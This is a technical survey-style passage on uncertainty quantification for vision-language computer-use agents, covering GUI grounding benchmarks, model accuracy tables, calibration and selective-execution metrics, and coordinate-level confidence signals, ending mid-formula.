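# Uncertainty Quantification for Vision-Language Models Acting as Computer-Use Agents on Graphical Interfaces

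## How a computer-use agent turns an instruction into a click, and how it misses

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates ordinary software by taking in a picture of the screen and sending back mouse clicks and keystrokes. Its central part is a vision-language model (VLM), a neural network that accepts images and text and produces text. These agents often click in the wrong place. Uncertainty quantification here means giving each click a risk score, which is higher when the click is more likely to be wrong. Software around the agent can then let low-risk clicks through and hold the others back to check them again, ask the user about them or refuse them.

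Most of the research dates from mid-2025 or later, and nearly all of it concerns single clicks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) covers only single clicks in order to separate clicking from planning, recovering from mistakes, and working out which of many steps ruined a task.

### From screenshot to coordinate

Suppose a user has right-clicked a file in a code editor to open a menu. The agent receives a 1,920 × 1,080 pixel screenshot and the instruction "click Copy Path". The VLM converts the image and the words into one sequence of numerical tokens, then writes its answer one token at a time, say "(1302, 655)". Ordinary code reads the coordinates from the text, moves the pointer there and clicks. Researchers use the term GUI (graphical user interface) grounding for turning an instruction and a screenshot into a screen position.

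Models usually write the click coordinates as text, according to *SafeGround* (2026), but GUI-Actor picks a position from the attention weights it places on parts of the image. Some models return a rectangle, and evaluators usually take its centre as the click. Some agents split the work between two models. In *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis* (2025), the general model GPT-4o plans and issues low-level instructions, and a smaller model, JEDI, turns each instruction into a concrete action.

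Coordinates can be pixels, fractions of the width and height between 0 and 1, or integers from 0 to 1,000. A model can locate the right button and still miss it by using the wrong convention or mixing two. Kumar and colleagues asked for fractions and found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned pixels on about 10% of calls, until a longer prompt reduced that to about 1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro mixed two conventions within one answer on about 10% of the calls that contained a click.

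To grade a click, evaluators compare it with a target box, a rectangle that an annotator has drawn around the correct element. With the click at $(\hat{x}, \hat{y})$ and the box running from $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_2, y_2)$, the point-in-box rule is

$$
\text{correct} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_1 < \hat{x} < x_2 \text{ and } y_1 < \hat{y} < y_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
$$

Accuracy is the average of this value over a dataset, and a click that scores 0 is a grounding error. If the "Copy Path" row of the menu runs from 1,210 to 1,450 horizontally and from 640 to 664 vertically, the click at (1302, 655) is correct. A click at (1302, 667) lands three pixels below the row, on "Copy Relative Path", and scores 0. A click at (300, 655), in a blank part of the window far from the menu, also scores 0.

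### Four sets of test screens

Most of the evidence on risk scores for clicks comes from four datasets. Each item has a screenshot, an instruction and a target box.

ScreenSpot-v2 is the easy benchmark, with 1,272 instructions across mobile, web and desktop interfaces. It is a version of the older ScreenSpot with ambiguous and wrong labels corrected by hand, according to *Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for GUI Grounding via Region Consistency* (2025). The targets are large. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the average target in the original ScreenSpot covers 2.01% of the image area. On a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, that is a square about 204 pixels on a side, far bigger than a toolbar button. The targets are this large partly because ScreenSpot's images are regions cropped from full-screen images, so the model has less to search through than a real agent would.

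Li and colleagues built ScreenSpot-Pro as a harder test. It has 1,581 instructions, each with its own screenshot, from 23 applications such as Photoshop, AutoCAD and MATLAB, plus common tasks in Windows, macOS and Linux. People with at least five years' experience of an application recorded the items during their normal work, using a shortcut key that captured the screen and let them draw a box around the target immediately. At least two annotators reviewed each item. The team favoured screens larger than 1,920 by 1,080 and captured both displays where a user had two. The average target covers 0.07% of the screenshot, equivalent to a square 38 pixels a side on a 1,920 by 1,080 screen, or 76 on a 3,840 by 2,160 one. The team also switched off monitor scaling, which probably makes the set somewhat harder than everyday use, since many people with high-resolution monitors enlarge the interface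 to read it.

Targets are harder to hit when they are small or have no text. ScreenSpot-Pro counts a target as an icon only if it has no text, and 62.6% of its targets have text. In *Enhancing Trustworthy GUI Grounding via Self-Critiqued Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025) report that their model, HyperClick-7B, hits 70.2% of text targets and 22.1% of icons in programming tools. In creative software, it hits 57.6% of text targets and 20.3% of icons.

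OSWorld-G covers desktop software. Kumar and colleagues describe it as "refusal-aware", meaning that an agent may have to decline to click when nothing on the screen matches the instruction. For six of the seven models they tested, OSWorld-G was harder than one of the two ScreenSpot sets and easier than the other.

UI-Vision, which Nayak and colleagues released in 2025, also covers desktop programs, from browsers and office tools to creative and entertainment software. Its grounding part has 5,479 instructions, by the counts in Zhang and colleagues' tables: 1,772 "basic" ones that name the element, 1,772 "functional" ones that describe what it does, and 1,935 "spatial" ones that identify it by its position relative to other elements. HyperClick-7B scores 35.3% on basic instructions, 32.1% on functional ones and 11.0% on spatial ones, so working out which element the instruction means is at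 least as much of a problem here as hitting it.

### Accuracy in 2026

Kumar and colleagues gave seven models one attempt at each instruction, without tools. The first four models below are open-weight, so anyone can download them and inspect their internals, while the last three are API-only, so outsiders see only their output. The figures are percentages of correct clicks.

| Model | ScreenSpot-v2 | ScreenSpot-Pro | OSWorld-G | UI-Vision |
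| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 88.3 | 27.4 | 34.1 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (4-bit) | 92.7 | 44.7 | 53.5 | 28.2 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 87.8 | 40.7 | 51.3 | 21.4 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 95.5 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 53.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.0 | 36.7 | 66.7 | 48.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.2 | 34.1 | 36.3 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.7 | 31.3 | 31.1 | 44.4 |

ScreenSpot-Pro has 1,581 items, so sampling error alone is about 2.4 percentage points either way. Large differences in that column are therefore informative, but small ones mean little. POINTS-GUI-G-8B, a small model specialised for grounding, comes first on three of the four datasets and trails GPT-5.4 by less than a point on the fourth.

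The bottom two rows look wrong, or at least seem to measure something other than grounding. All four open-weight models drop steeply from the easy dataset to the hard ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro barely drop, because they already score only around 45% on ScreenSpot-v2, where a free 7-billion-parameter model gets 88%. If small targets were the main limit on these two models, they would score far higher on this easy dataset. Mixed coordinate conventions could explain up to about ten points of Gemini's shortfall, since Kumar and colleagues' strict parser rejects such answers. The rest is unexplained, but some other part of the protocol probably lowers both models' scores substantially. Any conclusion about risk scores that relies on these rows deserves extra caution.

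Scores for the same model can differ widely between studies. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Zhang and colleagues list 88.8% and 26.8% on the two ScreenSpot sets, close to the 88.3% and 27.4% that Kumar and colleagues measured. On UI-Vision, however, Zhang and colleagues list 0.9%, while Kumar and colleagues measured 15.2%. This gap more likely comes from prompts, coordinate formats or the choice of items than from the model's visual ability.

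Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen quickly. When Li and colleagues released the dataset in early 2025, the best grounding model they tested, OS-Atlas-7B, scored 18.9%. Later that year HyperClick-7B reached 48.2%, and in 2026 POINTS-GUI-G-8B reached 58.3% in one attempt. The highest score that Kumar and colleagues cite is 85.4%, for GPT-5.4 with tools. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since, so 85.4% is best treated as a minimum for late 2026.

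### One attempt or several looks

That account includes two scores for GPT-5.4 on the same dataset, 36.7% and 85.4%. Kumar and colleagues obtained the lower score by giving the model a single attempt. The higher score comes from public leaderboard results in which the model could run Python code and repeatedly crop and enlarge parts of the screenshot before answering.

The small size of the targets explains a good deal of the gap. In Iterative Narrowing, one of the simple search methods that Li and colleagues tried, the model first guesses the target's location on the whole screenshot. Code then crops the image around that guess to half its width and height, the model guesses again on the crop, and the process repeats. Each crop quadruples the target's share of the image, as long as the target stays inside it. A typical ScreenSpot-Pro target takes up 0.07% of the screen, but after three crops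 it takes up 4.48% of the image, which is more than a typical ScreenSpot target does.

Cropping also improves aim. An error of 1% of the image width is 38 pixels on a 3,840-pixel-wide screenshot but fewer than 10 on a crop a quarter as wide. Many models shrink large images before processing them, while a crop from the original file keeps the full detail. Anthropic's interface, for example, reduces screenshots to 1,568 pixels on the long edge, so a 20-pixel icon on a 3,840-pixel screen shrinks to about 8 pixels. Avoiding this shrinkage cannot be the main reason cropping helps GPT-5.4, because OpenAI's interface accepted the full-size screenshots.

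The tools, the amount of computation and possibly the prompts all changed together in the leaderboard comparison, so it isn't a controlled experiment. Li and colleagues ran something closer to one. They kept OS-Atlas-7B as the clicking model, without further training, and added a search procedure called ScreenSeekeR. In this procedure, GPT-4o proposes regions likely to contain the target, using general knowledge of interfaces, such as that a "new" button tends to sit near a "delete" button. ScreenSeekeR ranks the regions using the clicking model's predictions, crops into the best ones, and has GPT-4o check the result. Accuracy rose from 18.9% to 48.1%. GPT-4o on its own scores 0.8% on this dataset in Zhang and colleagues' tables, so a model can be very useful for deciding where to look even if it rarely produces the right coordinates itself.

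A model can also be trained to narrow its focus step by step. *GUI-Spotlight* (2025) trains UI-TARS-1.5-7B to do this and reaches 52.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, where Kumar and colleagues measured 40.7% for the starting model in one attempt. All of these methods need several model calls per click, and a bad early crop can exclude the target.

In a single attempt, GPT-5.4 gets 63 clicks in 100 wrong, so a risk score that flags most clicks would be right more often than not. With zooming, it gets about 15 in 100 wrong, and those are presumably the clicks that a closer look doesn't fix. A score that works on single attempts may well fail when the agent can zoom. Kumar and colleagues reasonably used single attempts to compare vendors and open-weight models on equal terms, but their results describe an agent that nobody would choose to deploy on 4K screenshots.

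### Why a click needs a risk score more than an answer does

An agent's click takes effect as soon as the agent sends it, often with nobody watching, whereas a wrong sentence in a chat window has no effect until somebody acts on it. Many clicks, such as opening the wrong tab, are easy to undo. Others, such as sending a message, confirming a payment or permanently deleting a file, are hard or impossible to undo, so the risk score has to be computed before the agent acts.

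The consequences of a miss also matter, but the point-in-box rule doesn't measure them. Kumar and colleagues note that an agent can sometimes recover from a click just outside the target, whereas hitting some other control can set off an action that nobody asked for. In the menu example, a click in the blank part of the window closes the menu, and the agent can see this in the next screenshot and try again. A click three pixels too low copies a relative path, which the agent may then paste somewhere without any visible error. If "Delete" is a few rows further down, a click there may remove the file. In a dense interface, distance from the target is therefore a poor guide to harm.

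Large errors are common. For each of the four open-weight models they tested, Kumar and colleagues computed the radius of the circle around the click that would contain the centre of the target box 90% of the time. Depending on the model, the radius was 132 to 269 pixels on ScreenSpot-v2 and 833 to 1,547 pixels on ScreenSpot-Pro. Roughly one ScreenSpot-Pro click in ten therefore landed at least 833 pixels from the target's centre, which is over a fifth of the width of a 3,840-pixel screen. Those clicks were in the wrong part of the program, so more precise aim would not have corrected them.

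Zhang and colleagues point out that one wrong click in the middle of a task can make the whole task fail. Yet *SafeGround* observes that most grounding methods output a single point with no explicit estimate of its uncertainty.

### Confidence against accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro

Models already produce two numbers that might serve as measures of uncertainty. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the coordinate tokens as it wrote them, and stated confidence is the number it gives when asked how sure it is. Zhang and colleagues first compared both with actual accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. They tested general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL, and two models built for GUI work, UI-TARS and UI-TARS-1.5. The GUI models follow unusual instructions poorly because of their specialised training, so the researchers let them click first and then asked, in a second turn,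 for their confidence as a number between 0 and 1.

Both kinds of confidence came out higher than the accuracy the models achieved.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far confidence was from accuracy in three of the models. They sorted clicks into bins by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of clicks. The result, the expected calibration error, is 0 when confidence matches accuracy in every bin. It was 0.589 for UI-TARS-7B, 0.481 for UI-TARS-1.5 and 0.631 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. If confidence was too high in every bin, average confidence equals accuracy plus this error. UI-TARS-7B got 35.7% of ScreenSpot-Pro right, so its average confidence would be about 0.95. Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 26.8% right, which would put its average confidence at about 0.90. HyperClick-7B, which Zhang and colleagues trained with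 a reward for matching its confidence to the quality of its clicks, had a much lower error of 0.249, though that is still a large gap for a model that is right 48.2% of the time.

These numbers are large partly because of the choice of dataset. A model that reported 0.95 confidence on every question would have a calibration error of about 0.59 at UI-TARS-7B's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro. On ScreenSpot-v2, where UI-TARS-7B gets 91.6% right, the same constant confidence would give an error of about 0.03. The test is therefore good evidence that confidence fails to fall when the screens get harder, but weaker evidence about how overconfident these models are in general. Zhang and colleagues were also introducing a method to fix the problem, and a hard dataset shows that method at its best.

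Confidence scores that are too high on average can still be useful. If a model gave 0.97 to most of its correct clicks and 0.90 to most of its wrong ones, both numbers would be far too high on ScreenSpot-Pro, but a cut-off at 0.94 would still flag most of the errors.

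## What makes a confidence score good

A confidence score can rank clicks well without giving accurate probabilities, and which ability matters depends on how the software around the agent uses the score. Good ranking is enough to send the riskiest tenth of clicks to a person, but weighing the harm of a wrong payment against the inconvenience of interrupting the user requires accurate probabilities. In selective execution, the software carries out low-risk clicks and holds back the rest, so a good score leaves few errors among the clicks that go through. If the agent zooms in after a likely near miss but restarts its search after a likely wild one, the score has to indicate how far off the click is.

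Six invented clicks illustrate the usual measures. Their risk scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and the third, fifth and sixth clicks are wrong. The risk score of click $i$ is $r_i$, and $y_i$ is 1 if the click is wrong and 0 if it is right.

### Ranking wrong clicks above right ones

Researchers usually measure discrimination, the ability to tell wrong clicks from right ones, with AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a randomly chosen wrong click has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half:

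$$
\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{wrong}} N_{\text{right}}} \sum_{i \text{ wrong}} \; \sum_{j \text{ right}} \left[ \mathbf{1}(r_i > r_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(r_i = r_j) \right]
$$

An AUROC of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means chance. The six clicks form nine pairs of one wrong and one right click. Only one pair is misordered, because the wrong click at 0.3 ranks below the right click at 0.5, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89.

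AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on the share of clicks that are wrong. This makes it suitable for comparing models of different accuracy, but it doesn't show how often a flag will be correct. Suppose a score flags 80% of wrong clicks and 20% of right ones. POINTS-GUI-G-8B gets 95.5% of the 1,272 ScreenSpot-v2 items right, so the score would flag about 46 wrong clicks and 243 right ones, and about five in six flags would be false alarms. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gets 15.2% of UI-Vision items right, so about 96% of the same score's flags would be correct there.

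AUROC also treats a three-pixel miss the same as a thousand-pixel miss. To see whether the strict box rule affected their results, Kumar and colleagues widened every target box by 5 and then 10 pixels. The signal with the highest AUROC stayed the same for every open-weight model on every dataset.

### Stating true probabilities

A score is calibrated if, among clicks with a stated risk of 20%, about 20% are wrong. For $N$ clicks sorted by score into bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$, the expected calibration error (ECE) from the ScreenSpot-Pro comparison above can be written as

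$$
\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N} \left| \,\text{error rate}(B_m) - \text{average risk score}(B_m) \right|
$$

ECE depends on how the six clicks are binned. If the three with the lowest scores form one bin and the three with the highest form another, the average scores are 0.2 and 0.7, the error rates are 1/3 and 2/3, and ECE is 0.083. With a single bin, ECE is 0.05, and with one bin per click, it is 0.317.

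The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared gap between the score and what happened:

$$
\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (r_i - y_i)^2
$$

The Brier score for the six clicks is 0.89/6, or about 0.148, and lower is better. Halving every confidence score keeps the clicks in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the Brier score rises to about 0.254. The table adds two other ways of scoring the same clicks.

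| Risk scores | AUROC | ECE (two bins) | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 0.89 | 0.083 | 0.148 |
| All halved | 0.89 | 0.275 | 0.254 |
| 1/3 for the safest three, 2/3 for the others | 0.67 | 0 | 0.222 |
| 0.5 for every click | 0.50 | 0 | 0.250 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated, since half the clicks are wrong, and useless, since it gives no reason to hold back one click rather than another. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) explains what such a score lacks by splitting the expected Brier score into three parts:

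$$
\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\text{Var}(y)}_{\text{difficulty}} - \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid r]\big)}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(r - \mathbb{E}[y \mid r])^2\big]}_{\text{miscalibration}}
$$

Difficulty depends only on the error rate and is 0.25 here. Sharpness is how much the true error rate varies from one score value to another. A constant score has zero sharpness, so its Brier score stays at 0.25. In the third row of the table, the error rate differs between the two groups, which gives a sharpness of 0.028 and lowers the Brier score to 0.222.

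A forecaster can sometimes lower calibration error by discarding information. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, under every previously known calibration measure, always predicting the base rate can score better than honestly reporting informative probabilities. In a limited sample, honest forecasts of 10% and 90% will each differ somewhat from their observed frequencies by chance, whereas a constant forecast has only one frequency to match.

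A real agent showed a similar pattern to the halved scores. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) used the token probabilities of an agent's last step as its confidence on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Temperature scaling, which adjusts confidences with one fitted constant, cut ECE from 0.424 to 0.139 but barely changed AUROC, which went from 0.614 to 0.610. The Brier score fell from 0.413 to 0.258, still slightly worse than the score of exactly 0.25 that comes from giving every answer a confidence of 0.5.

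Many risk scores aren't probabilities. A distance between internal activations, for example, has no upper limit, so it must be converted to the range from 0 to 1 before ECE is meaningful. Kumar and colleagues do this with isotonic regression, which fits the best non-decreasing map from scores to error rates on a calibration set of held-out labelled clicks. The map removes the difference between the original and the halved scores, because both rank the clicks in the same order. It also gives every click close to the base error rate when the score is uninformative, which produces a low ECE. A low ECE after this step is therefore weak evidence that a score is good unless its AUROC or Brier score is also good.

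### Carrying out only the safest clicks

For selective execution, the software sets a cut-off $t$ and carries out every click with a risk score of at most $t$. Coverage is the share of clicks it carries out, and selective risk is the error rate among them:

$$
\text{coverage}(t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \mathbf{1}(r_i \le t), \qquad
\text{risk}(t) = \frac{\sum_i y_i \,\mathbf{1}(r_i \le t)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(r_i \le t)}
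$$

The risk-coverage curve plots the error rate among executed clicks against the fraction of clicks executed. Executing only the two highest-confidence clicks gives an error rate of 0, executing the top three gives 1/3, and executing all six gives 1/2. The curve needn't rise steadily. Adding the fourth click lowers the error rate from 1/3 to 1/4 because that click is right.

The area under the curve, AURC, averages the risk over all levels of coverage. For the six clicks, averaging the six points gives 0.247. Random ordering would give 0.5, the overall error rate, and an oracle that places every right click before every wrong one would give 0.192. Some papers plot the accuracy of the retained answers instead. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) notes that the area under that curve is one minus AURC and carries the same information.

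AURC reacts strongly to errors among the very safest clicks. Take two orderings of six clicks, from safest to riskiest, with R for right and W for wrong: R W R R W W and R R W W R W. Each has two pairs out of order, so both have an AUROC of 7/9, but the AURC is 0.33 for the first ordering and 0.29 for the second. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) treats this sensitivity as a defect and proposes counting the errors that get through as a share of all clicks, including the held-back ones. The area under that curve depends only on accuracy $a$ and AUROC:

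$$
\text{AUGRC} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2 + a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC})
$$

Confident errors do matter for an agent that carries out only its safest clicks, though, so the sensitivity isn't always a fault. Coverage at a target risk is a more direct measure, and *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) reports it for identifying molecules. If an operator accepts one error in every four clicks, the example agent can carry out four of its six clicks.

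Because even a perfect ordering leaves errors at full coverage, AURC depends heavily on the model's accuracy. The prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) tries to remove that dependence by measuring how much of the possible improvement over random ordering a score achieves:

$$
\text{PRR} = \frac{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{score}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{oracle}}}
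$$

A perfect ordering scores 1, a random one 0, and one that is worse than random scores below 0. The six clicks score 0.82.

Unfortunately, researchers use the name for several different calculations. In the version that *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) describes, an oracle replaces each rejected prediction with the right answer, and the curve shows the errors left in the whole dataset. This version is AUROC on another scale. Let $e$ be the error rate. A wrong click stays in the dataset until all riskier clicks have gone, which on average means half the wrong clicks and a share $1 - \text{AUROC}$ of the right ones. The area under the curve is therefore $e\,[e/2 + (1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})]$, compared with $e/2$ for random ordering and $e^2/2$ for a perfect one, and the ratio of the differences is

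$$
\text{PRR}_{\text{original}} = 2 \cdot \text{AUROC} - 1 .
$$

Accuracy has cancelled out. For the six clicks, this version gives 0.78.

*ReDAct* (2026), a paper on agents that hand uncertain decisions to a larger model, uses the accuracy of the retained predictions. It stops at 50% rejection because rejecting nearly everything would inflate the result. Kumar and colleagues also stop at 50%. Averaging over zero to three rejections gives the six clicks a PRR of 0.61. The same data can have a PRR of 0.78, 0.82 or 0.61, depending on the convention.

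These conventions probably explain a disagreement in the literature. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025) prefers PRR because its normalisation supposedly makes it resilient to an imbalance between right and wrong answers. Kumar and colleagues warn that PRR depends on accuracy and is easiest to interpret when the models being compared have similar accuracy. The derivation above supports the claim of resilience for the original curve, but it doesn't carry over to the retained-accuracy curve that both papers use. Kumar and colleagues' own results on ScreenSpot-Pro support their warning. For each open-weight model, the table lists the signal with the highest AUROC.

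| Model | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | PRR, up to 50% rejection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 27.4 | 0.883 | 0.861 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 40.7 | 0.877 | 0.809 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (4-bit) | 44.7 | 0.889 | 0.802 |
| POINTS-GUI-G-8B | 58.3 | 0.881 | 0.702 |

The scores rank errors about equally well in every row, but PRR falls as accuracy rises. When most clicks are wrong, a perfect ordering would reject only wrong clicks, and a real score can match it by keeping right clicks out of the half it rates riskiest. When most clicks are right, a perfect ordering removes every error within a few rejections, so a real score has to place those few errors almost at the top of its ranking to match it. On UI-Vision, where Qwen2.5-VL-7B is right 15.2% of the time, its best signal has an AUROC of 0.816 and a PRR of 0.877. On ScreenSpot-v2, where POINTS-GUI-G-8B is right 95.5% of the time, its best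 signal has a higher AUROC, 0.843, but a PRR of only 0.657, so comparing the two by PRR would wrongly favor the UI-Vision signal.

Tied scores are another problem. A signal that counts how many of five repeated clicks agree can take only a few values, so hundreds of items share the same score and the software must execute all of them or none. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found that one common implementation of AURC treats each tied item as a separate step, which adds considerable noise. Small differences in AURC or PRR between papers may therefore come from the code. More broadly, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) describes the metrics and benchmark culture of the young literature on agents as still fluid.

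### Ranking misses by how far off they are

To compare misses on targets of different sizes, Kumar and colleagues divide the distance from the click $\mathbf{c}_i$ to the centre of the target box $\mathbf{c}_i^\star$ by the square root of the box's width times its height:

$$
d_{\text{norm},i} = \frac{\lVert \mathbf{c}_i - \mathbf{c}_i^\star \rVert}{\sqrt{w_i h_i}}
$$

The "Copy Path" row in the menu example is 240 pixels wide and 24 high, so the divisor is about 76 pixels. The click three pixels below the row is 32 pixels from its centre, so its normalised distance is 0.42. The click in the blank part of the window is 1,030 pixels away, so its normalised distance is 13.6.

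The measure works better for roughly square targets than for long, thin ones such as menu rows, text fields and address bars. A click near the right-hand end of the same row, 110 pixels from the centre, is correct but has a distance of 1.45, over three times that of the near miss below the row.

The area under the sparsification error curve, AUSE, measures whether the risk score puts the largest errors first. It comes from *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018), a paper on estimating motion between video frames. One removes the items with the highest risk scores bit by bit and tracks the average error of those that remain. An oracle does the same using the true errors, and AUSE is the area between the two curves:

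$$
\text{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \big( E_{\text{score}}(\varphi) - E_{\text{oracle}}(\varphi) \big)\, d\varphi
$$

where $\varphi$ is the fraction of items remaining and $E$ is their average error. Zero means a perfect ordering. Kumar and colleagues compute it on wrong clicks only and use $\log(1 + d_{\text{norm}})$ as the error, so that a few enormous misses don't swamp the rest.

Suppose the three wrong clicks in the example, with risk scores of 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9, have normalised distances of 13.6, 0.42 and 3. Their logged errors are then 2.68, 0.35 and 1.39. If the riskiest click is removed first, the average error rises from 1.47 to 1.51 to 2.68 as the set shrinks from three clicks to one. The oracle's averages are 1.47, 0.87 and 0.35. The average gap between the score and the oracle is 0.99, compared with about 0.58 if clicks are removed at random. A score can therefore detect errors almost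 perfectly and still be worse than random at ranking those errors by size. This happens here because the largest error has the lowest risk score of the three.

AUSE has no fixed upper limit. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) points out that raw AUSE also depends on both the size of the errors and the quality of the ranking. A dataset with larger misses tends to have a larger AUSE, so the raw number can be used to compare signals on the same clicks but not to compare datasets. *How Uncertain Is the Grade?* (2026) avoids this problem by counting the pairs of items that have the same order under the uncertainty score and the true error. For the wrong clicks above, only one pair in three agrees, compared with one in two expected by chance.

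### Argus, and whether detection and severity favour the same signal

Much of the evidence on how signals perform comes from Argus, a benchmark that Kumar and colleagues published in June 2026. It tests 27 post-hoc signals, which work on existing models without retraining. Argus applies all 27 to four open-weight models on four datasets, giving 16 cells, where a cell is one model tested on one dataset. Three API-only models add 12 cells, but for these Argus uses only the eight signals that need nothing beyond the model's output. Kumar and colleagues dropped the rest rather than approximate them, so that each signal has the same formula for open-weight and API-only models.

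Kumar and colleagues built the benchmark mainly to learn whether the best signal for one model or dataset is also best for another, and found that this is only partly true. For each item, they recorded the model's single most likely click, five randomly sampled clicks, three clicks in response to reworded instructions and three on altered screenshots. They counted repeated clicks within 50 pixels of each other as the same click. They included a signal only if it could handle coordinates faithfully and took no more than 30 minutes per cell to compute from the recorded clicks. They used 20% of the items in each cell to fit probability maps and any signal that needs training, tested on the other 80%, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. Because the splits reshuffle the same clicks, consistent results across them don't guarantee similar results on new screens.

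The signal that detected errors best, by AUROC, also ranked misses best, by AUSE, in 9 of the 12 API-only cells but in only 2 of the 16 open-weight cells, both involving POINTS-GUI-G-8B.

The figure of 2 in 16 somewhat overstates the conflict. For POINTS-GUI-G-8B on ScreenSpot-v2, for example, the detection winner and the severity winner were different classifiers, both trained on the model's hidden states (its internal activations). The two tie at an AUROC of 0.843, yet the cell counts as a disagreement. Counting winners also doesn't show how much worse the severity ranking would be if an operator used the best detector for both jobs.

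Different signals do seem to work best for detection and severity. Signals based on hidden states performed best in 13 of the 16 open-weight cells for detection but only 4 for severity. Signals that compare several clicks on the same item performed best in 11 for severity. A plausible reason is that repeated clicks scatter across the screen when the model can't locate the target, which is also when its clicks land farthest from the target.

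Kumar and colleagues suggest that agreement was higher among the API-only models because eight signals leave fewer ways to disagree. That can only be part of the explanation, since two winners picked at random from eight signals would match in one or two of the 12 cells. The API-only panel also lacks hidden-state signals, which account for most of the disagreement in the open-weight cells.

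## Signals from inside the model: token probabilities, hidden states and attention

When an open-weight model generates a click, anyone running it can read each token's probability and hidden state, the activations from which the model computed that probability. They can also read the attention weights, which show how strongly the model used earlier tokens when computing each new one. All three signals come from the run that produces the click, so a risk score can use them without running the model again.

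None of these internal signals is available for the API-only models in Argus. Kumar and colleagues report that OpenAI has withdrawn token probabilities from its reasoning models, Google has switched them off for Gemini 3.x, and Anthropic never offered them.

### Why token probability fits coordinates badly

Many GUI models write a coordinate one digit at a time. At step $k$ the model gives every token $v$ in its vocabulary a probability $p_k(v)$, then writes one of them, $w_k$. For a response of $L$ tokens, three standard risk scores are

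$$
r_{\text{max}} = 1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k} \max_v p_k(v), \qquad
r_{\text{seq}} = -\sum_{k} \log p_k(w_k), \qquad
r_{\text{ent}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k} H_k ,
$$

where $H_k = -\sum_v p_k(v)\log p_k(v)$ is the entropy at step $k$. The first score averages the maximum token probability, though some researchers take the lowest value instead of the average. The second is based on sequence probability, the chance of writing exactly this string. The third, mean token entropy, takes account of the whole distribution at each step. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and 2.30 when ten digits are equally likely.

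A factual question usually has one right answer, but a click can correctly land on any of hundreds or thousands of pixels. The "Copy Path" row in the menu example is 240 pixels wide. Suppose a model puts all its probability on one correct vertical coordinate and spreads the horizontal coordinate evenly from 1,300 to 1,399. Every click it could make is correct, yet each has a sequence probability of only 0.01. A second model splits its probability evenly between one point in the row and one point in the wrong menu, so each click has a sequence probability of 0.5 and half of them miss. Ranking clicks by sequence probability would therefore make the first model look far riskier than the second.

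Digits also differ in importance, but all three scores weight them equally. On a grid from 0 to 999, writing 602 instead of 502 moves the click by a tenth of the screen, while writing 503 moves it by a thousandth.

Most responses also contain brackets, commas and the name of the action, which the model can predict easily. *Learning from Reliable Negatives* (2026) found that on ScreenSpot-v2, 71.5% of coordinate tokens had a probability below 0.6, while 78.1% of the other tokens were above 0.9. Averaging over the whole response therefore hides uncertainty about the coordinates. For example, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) report in *How Many Pixels Is a Digit Worth?* that the GUI agent MAI-UI-8B had an average token probability of 0.952 on ScreenSpot-v2, where it got 94.5% of clicks right, and 0.939 on ScreenSpot-Pro, where it got 49.4% right.

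### The Peak Sharpness Score

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding GUI Agent Localization Biases through Logit Sharpness*, designed a score for coordinates. They reasoned that because digits have an order, a model that has found its target and writes 6 should also give some probability to 5 and 7 but little to 1. They therefore expected a smooth peak in the digit probabilities to indicate a correct click.

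The Peak Sharpness Score (PSS) uses the digits that largely determine the position, such as the 7 and the 2 in "[0.71, 0.23]". Let $v_0, \dots, v_9$ be the values that the model gives the ten digits, $m$ the largest of them and $p$ the digit with that value. Let $s_i = v_i - v_{i-1}$ be the step from one digit's value to the next. If $p$ is between 1 and 8, the average slopes on the two sides of the peak are

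$$
a_{\text{left}} = \frac{s_1 + \dots + s_p}{p}, \qquad
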